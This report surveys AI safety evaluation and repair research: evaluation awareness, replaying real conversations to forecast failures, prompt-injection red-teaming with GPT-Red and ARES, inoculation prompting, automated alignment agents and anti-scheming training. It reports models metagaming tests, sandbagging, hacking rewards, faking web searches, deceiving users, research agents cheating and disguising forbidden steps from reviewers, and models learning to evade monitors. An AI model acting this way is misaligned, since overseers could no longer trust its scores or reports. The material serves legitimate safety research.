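Test awareness is even harder to measure when a model doesn't write it down. In an OpenAI test that pressures an agent to falsify a log, the share of attempts with metagaming fell from 54.9% at a late checkpoint of o3's capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about graders or had only stopped writing about them. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Mythos has behaved as if it recognised a test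 while its written reasoning showed no sign of this.

Probes of a model's internal activity might detect some of this unspoken awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* combines them with steering, which means changing that activity to see how behaviour responds. It also reports that awareness in several open models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. If that holds more widely, adding realistic names and file paths won't fix a test whose basic request makes no sense.

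### Why six models did worse in the test

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared the same models' success rates in a test and in real use. They studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. The real decisions depended on a distinction similar to the one in the test and came from de-identified records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

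All six models succeeded less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in the test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Even the rates in real use are far above those Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT conversations, perhaps because a sudden warning in the middle of a task looks like something a tester would plant.

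What the models thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised it. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder and finds a note saying that the folder must stay. If the agent thinks the test is about respecting warnings, it will probably leave the folder alone. If it thinks the test is about resisting prompt injection, it may treat the note as a planted instruction and ignore it. Infobae reports these success rates for the test:

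| Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model inferred that the test was about respecting warnings | 61.3% |
| Model inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

These figures alone don't show that the guess caused the behaviour. A model might have ignored the warning for some other reason and mentioned prompt injection only as a justification. Hsu and Arnesen therefore tested this by varying what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling the models the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it substantially.

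*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined how the open model Qwen3-32B responded to a set of safety prompts. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning described a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the prompt as a test of its boundaries. A tester who only counts how often a model mentions being tested would miss this difference.

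The direction of OpenAI's result is unusual because a model that wants to look safe should do better in a safety test, but these models often misunderstood what would look safe. The usual fear could still apply, even to this test. If later models guess the test's objective more often, their scores could rise without any change in how they treat real warnings.

A model trained to hack its rewards can also look worse in a test than in ordinary use. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable training environments they could find. The model refused harmful requests from ordinary users as reliably as the normal version did. But it sometimes carried out such requests when the researchers told it that someone would grade the task and made the grader clearly visible. This is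 consistent with the earlier experiment in which o3's honesty depended on what it had learned about its grader.

### What the test could still show

OpenAI reports that models with better scores in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. The test gave the wrong success rate for each model, but its scores could still help a developer choose between two versions.

The ranking isn't reliable for small differences in test score, because the gap between the test score and the rate in real use varied by as much as 27.2 points between models. In principle, a model that scored up to 27 points lower than another in the test could still do better in real use. This variation also means that a developer can't work out the rate in real use by adding the same number of points to every test score.

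Having only six models also limits the result. If each model were equally likely to do better in either setting, all six would do worse in the test about 1.6% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the direction of the gap. But this calculation assumes the models are independent, and models from one developer share much of their training. Hsu and Arnesen also found the largest gaps in the models that most often wrote down a wrong objective. A relationship across six models is weak evidence, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

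The test cases only roughly matched real ones. Test writers may choose warnings that are harder to interpret than those in ordinary coding work, so some of the gap might remain even if no model recognised the test. The experiment with stated objectives shows that a model's beliefs can change its test score, but not how much of the gap they explain. The findings also concern only one kind of decision, so they don't show that tests for deception or dangerous abilities err in the same direction.

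### Replaying real conversations with a new model

If invented tests are unlike real use, developers can build tests from real conversations instead. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next response. A grader then checked these responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, while an automated audit looked for new kinds. The researchers used the share of responses with a given failure as their forecast of how often it would occur after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company has begun to use the method alongside its other safety checks.

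The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They updated their method after GPT-5.4's release, but finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of failure in that model before looking at the rates in real use. They made the forecasts for the two earlier models in the forecasting comparison after looking at the rates.

They compared the replay method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the rate of one type of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts in 7. Across all the forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

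For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared replay with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each failure would be exactly as common as it had been with the previous model. Replay did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure but was no more accurate overall. It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. This makes replay most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but a developer can't know in advance which failure rates will change substantially.

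The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Replay was better at discovering this failure than at predicting its rate. Williams and colleagues applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, and found that the automated audit would have detected it before release.

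To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the kind of conversation were the same, so any difference from the real failure rate had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. The simulated environment was the main source of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the replay system generated responses slightly differently from the live product, and has since fixed this.

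Replay also made the conversations much less recognisable as tests. The detector classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. Metagaming appeared in 0.076% of replayed conversations and 0.12% of real ones.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the new model may open a file or run a command that the old one didn't, and its tools then have no recorded result to return. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would defeat the purpose of the test, since the model could do real damage.

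Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the missing tool results. This simulator had the original conversation, so it could reuse a recorded result when the new model made the same call. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood during that conversation. For other calls, it could look up similar ones from past sessions or use read-only access to network services.

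The team tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. GPT-5.4 then compared pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

This is good evidence that the replayed conversations look realistic to a judge as capable as GPT-5.4, but a more capable model might notice inconsistencies that GPT-5.4 missed. OpenAI warns that a setting that looks realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Developers therefore have to keep checking results from replayed conversations against real use, even when each conversation began with a real request.

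Replay has other limits. The ChatGPT forecasts left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through OpenAI's programming interface, so the forecast rates may not apply to them. Old conversations can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million.

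Outside researchers can use a weaker version of the method that doesn't depend on a developer sharing its records. The team replayed 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three GPT-5 models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, a modest improvement on the 50% expected from guessing.

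### Anthropic's case for evidence beyond realistic tests

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models recognised some evaluations and changed their behaviour. The company thinks they may do so more consistently than researchers believe, because existing measures of this awareness are imperfect. Its 2026 risk report describes this measurement problem as unsolved.

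Another concern in the report is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. A model might do this on a test of dangerous abilities because a person told it to, or by its own choice, such as to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Its low score would then look like a lack of ability. In OpenAI's warnings test, by contrast, models often did badly because they had misunderstood the objective. Scores alone can't show which of these explanations is correct.

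Anthropic is making its tests more realistic by building scenarios from real internal transcripts and running them on realistic infrastructure. It also plans to rely on other evidence, such as monitoring after deployment, so that its safety case doesn't depend entirely on models mistaking the tests for real use.

Monitoring observes real work, so it doesn't need a convincing imitation, but the model's awareness of being monitored can still affect its behaviour. The risk report acknowledges that models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers believe, which would weaken confidence that they can't exploit gaps in the monitoring. Monitoring also finds failures only once the model is in use, so developers still need a way to catch the most harmful ones beforehand.

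## What happens when discovered failures are put back into training?

When developers train a model on failures that a search has found, the model usually stops making most of those mistakes. It is harder to show that the repair covers cases nobody collected, that the model still helps with harmless requests, and that a test is still valid after its contents have influenced training. Published repairs range from a few thousand examples written by hand to a run that used about as much computing power as the reward-based training of a commercial model, and none of them removed every failure.

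### Matching the repair to the cause

Once a failure has been confirmed by reproducing it and checking the judge's verdict, the developer changes the training to repair it and tests the new model. Confirmation matters because training on a false alarm can do damage. For example, if a judge wrongly flags a deletion that the user asked for, training on that case teaches the agent to ignore its user.

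If the hypothetical coding agent deleted a user's notes in 7 of 50 attempts, the developer could add training examples in which an agent leaves such notes alone. They could correct the reward so that a rollout earns 0 if unrelated files change. They could change the training environment by putting files without backups in many more task folders, much as OpenAI added conflicting user edits for its Codex models. Or they could change the instructions the agent gets during training, which can affect what it learns from a faulty reward.

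Whether to add training tasks or change the reward depends on why the failure occurred. If rollouts that deleted notes received full reward, adding more tasks with such notes would only give the agent more practice at deleting them. If the reward already penalised the deletion but no training task contained such notes, changing the reward would not help.

### An early test of adversarial training

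Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training the model on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), from Redwood Research, tried this on a deliberately simple task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They had a language model continue fan-fiction stories by one sentence and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The classifier failed when it accepted such a continuation.

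In the first round, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3 then paraphrased these to produce thousands more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new classifier, replacing some of the ordinary training passages with the new ones to keep the total the same.

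Contractors took about twice as long to fool the final classifier. Their average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But these times depend on who is searching. The contractors' examples against the final classifier were often borderline, while members of the research team used the same tool to find worse ones, with direct injuries.

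The effect on ordinary text was too small to measure. Among 100,033 random passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. With so few misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so it might have changed several-fold without this test detecting it.

All the classifiers also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the generator could try another sentence. But a chat assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be of little use.

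### An attacker that trains with its targets

Another weakness of a fixed collection of attacks is that a model can learn to resist the patterns in it but remain vulnerable to new ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained alongside the models it attacked. The attacker mainly looks for prompt injections, such as instructions hidden in an email or file that an agent reads.

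In each round, the training system picks a task, a defending model and one place where outside text could reach that model. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits one. It gets no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place, and gets a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the task. As defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

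In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When the team trained it against nine defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, which suggests that it had learned to target weaknesses specific to each model. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust on held-out tests than those trained against a fixed one. Earlier, Liu, Jiang and colleagues had used one model as both attacker and defender in *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025), and reported safety improvements of up to 95% across 12 benchmarks.

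OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To check whether the model had learned more than those particular attacks, the team trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and every task in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6's failure rate varied enormously between tests:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
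|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, placed in a chat message | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in a copy of a 2025 red-teaming contest | Under 4% |
| Held-out stronger attacks, datasets and software tasks | 11% to just under 50%, depending on the set |

The first figure comes from OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (2026). The tests in the last row differ most from the training data, so they are the best evidence of how far the repair extends. They also show a large improvement over older models. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that over 90% of some of the strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, released in August 2025, and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6.

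GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that human contestants had written for the 2025 contest. But they wrote those attacks for older models and couldn't adapt them to this one. GPT-Red could adapt, and it succeeded in 84% of the contest's scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for the humans. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a low success rate for GPT-Red doesn't show how the model would fare against a different attacker. MIT Technology Review reports that people still find attacks that GPT-Red misses, and that GPT-Red is weaker at attacks that use images or long conversations.

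OpenAI points out that a model can become harder to attack simply by doing less. It checked GPT-5.6's general abilities and its tendency to refuse legitimate requests, and reports that the gains in robustness didn't come from weaker abilities or from refusing more of those requests.

### Repairing the reward model before the policy

Finding attacks doesn't help much if the reward model scores the harmful response above the safe one. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for failures in the policy and the reward model together. An attacking model writes a harmful request and two example responses, one harmful and one safe. *ARES* checks whether the policy responds harmfully and whether the reward model gives harmful text a high score.

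ARES adds the request to the policy's training data if only the policy fails, and the pair of responses to the reward model's data if only the reward model fails. Cases in which both fail go into both sets, and these are the most serious because further training would reward the harm. Both sets also include general helpfulness examples and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. ARES retrains the reward model first, then uses it to train the policy.

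The team tested ARES on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that had already been through some reward-based training for helpfulness. One comparison model went through the same two repairs with a general safety dataset of 10,800 pairs instead of failures found in this particular system:

| | Before repair | General safety data | ARES | ARES without the harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, StrongReject benchmark | 79% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
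| Safe responses, HarmBench benchmark | 75% | 88% | 95% | Not given |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest benchmark | 7% | 9% | 10% | 19% |

The last column shows what a developer could miss by testing only harmful requests. Leaving out the harmless ones raised the safety score by two percentage points but nearly doubled the rate of mistaken refusals.

Correcting the reward model also seems to have helped. When Liang and colleagues repaired only the policy, using 3,000 successful attacks and the original reward model, 86% of its responses on HarmBench were safe. The full method reached 91% with 2,000 samples.

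In a second round of red-teaming, the share of attempts that exposed a vulnerability fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. This is strong evidence that the repair worked against the kinds of attack ARES generates, but the second round did not use a new kind of attacker. The method covers only single text messages and isn't designed to stop attacks that append an optimised string of characters. Liang and colleagues think that removing the last few failures would make the model refuse too much, because many of those failures involve requests that reasonable people might disagree about.

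### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

When developers can't correct a reward, or don't know exactly where it is wrong, they can use inoculation prompting, which leaves the faulty data or reward in place and changes the instructions in the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) give the example of training data in which code passes the supplied tests but fails on other inputs. They change the prompts to ask for that kind of code. A model trained on the original prompts may learn to cheat whenever it writes code, whereas one trained on the altered prompts can learn to cheat only when asked.

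Across four settings, the method reduced how much unwanted behaviour models learned without substantially reducing the skills they were meant to learn. Instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training worked better as inoculation, so a developer can compare candidate instructions with little compute before a long run. These experiments fine-tuned models on examples rather than training them with rewards.

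The model may still be capable of the misbehaviour, however. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), examined models that had been trained on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious. The models seemed well behaved under ordinary instructions, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back. Instructions that mentioned writing code, even secure code, also brought it back to some degree. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that an instruction could trigger misbehaviour if it was worded like the inoculation prompt but meant the opposite. A developer who uses this repair therefore has to test the model with instructions like those in training, including harmless ones.

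### AI agents that search for repairs

Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can run the many experiments needed to choose between repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, and paired each with a small open model. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw its score before trying again.

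The score came from three to five public benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark b, it measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result of 1 the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values, which is the kth root of the product of k values. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. Using the geometric mean therefore makes it hard to succeed by fitting only some of the tests. The agents never saw the test questions, and the team rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's results in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

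The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures beat the original model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. Chen and colleagues used this hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so they used Petri, Anthropic's auditor agent, for the final test. The chosen methods did better than the original models for almost every failure and length of conversation, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement didn't generalise.

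Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their idea, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about 2 percentage points in their score, the top one would appear about 5 points better than it was. The comparison shows that agents can test many ideas, but not that they have better ideas than people.

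Anthropic's monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), though the true rate could be higher. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents created training data that imitated a benchmark's format, some disguised a forbidden step from the reviewer, and some cheated in more than one way. None of the detected cases became a reported result.

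In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 had used Petri to guide its search, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

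These methods need a failure that someone has already defined and can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research on problems that are harder to measure could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a repair that hadn't worked, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

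### A thirtyfold drop in covert actions

Repairs are especially hard to confirm when the failure involves concealment. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published results of training against scheming. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). They taught versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. Under these principles, the model must not deceive, must report violations, and must refuse and alert someone if it can't comply.

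To test whether the effects of training carried over to other tasks, other researchers built the tests separately from the training tasks, using different methods. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but some of the remaining failures were serious.

The improvement was much smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, where a model might, for example, claim to have fixed code that it hadn't. Deception in these conversations fell by slightly more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two results use different measures, so they aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI didn't know why the second reduction was smaller.

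One possible reason is that the training also made models more likely to recognise when they were being tested, and this recognition can itself reduce covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. A model that avoids deception only when it recognises a test could get the same test results as one that has stopped deceiving people.

### Keeping monitors and tests out of training

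A monitor's output is an obvious candidate for a reward, since it already identifies bad behaviour. But rewarding a model for passing a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to avoid detection without stopping the behaviour.

The same concern applies to a model's written reasoning. OpenAI says that reading it is a useful check only if training puts no pressure on it, and urges developers to avoid practices that would make it less revealing. Developers can limit that pressure by hiding the reasoning from any automated grader whose score affects training, so that the grader can't directly reward reassuring thoughts or penalise incriminating ones. The anti-scheming training complicates this check because it taught models to reason about the principles. A model that cites them might be following them or only repeating what it learned to write.

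Developers can overfit to a test without training on its questions, for example by trying 50 repairs and releasing the one with the best test score. They therefore need one set of cases for training, another for choosing between repairs, and a third that they don't use until the end. Cases that differ only in wording belong in the same set, because otherwise the final test would mostly measure whether the model remembers its training. Once a real incident has been used in training, a test built from it is no longer held out, though it can still show whether the old failure has returned.

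### What a convincing repair has to show

The developer would first repeat the coding agent's original task. If the agent deleted the notes in 7 of 50 attempts before the repair and in none of 50 after it, the repair almost certainly had some effect. But after 50 attempts without a deletion, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%.

The next tests should vary the situation. The developer might train on folders with notes and photographs but hold out all database cases, as OpenAI held out all software tasks for GPT-5.6. Some held-out cases should closely resemble the original failure, since a repaired model may misbehave only in that context. A fresh search by people or models that didn't supply the training examples would also help, if they spend equal effort on the old and new versions of the agent.

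The retrained agent also has to keep doing its job. If a user asks it to delete an old folder, it should do so, and the developer can compare how often the original and retrained versions refuse such requests or ask for unnecessary confirmation. Giving a control model the same amount of ordinary safety training would show whether the collected failures contributed anything. Repeating the retraining with several random seeds would show whether the result was luck, which is possible because otherwise identical runs can differ a lot in behaviour that the reward doesn't determine.

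Evidence that a repair worked accumulates slowly in real use. If the old agent destroyed a user's notes once in every 10,000 tasks, the developer would need about 30,000 tasks without a loss to be fairly confident that the rate had fallen at all, and 300,000 to show that it had fallen at least tenfold. Both figures assume that the mix of tasks stays the same and that someone notices every loss. Later training can also undo a repair. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a developer who continues training would have to run the held-out tests again.
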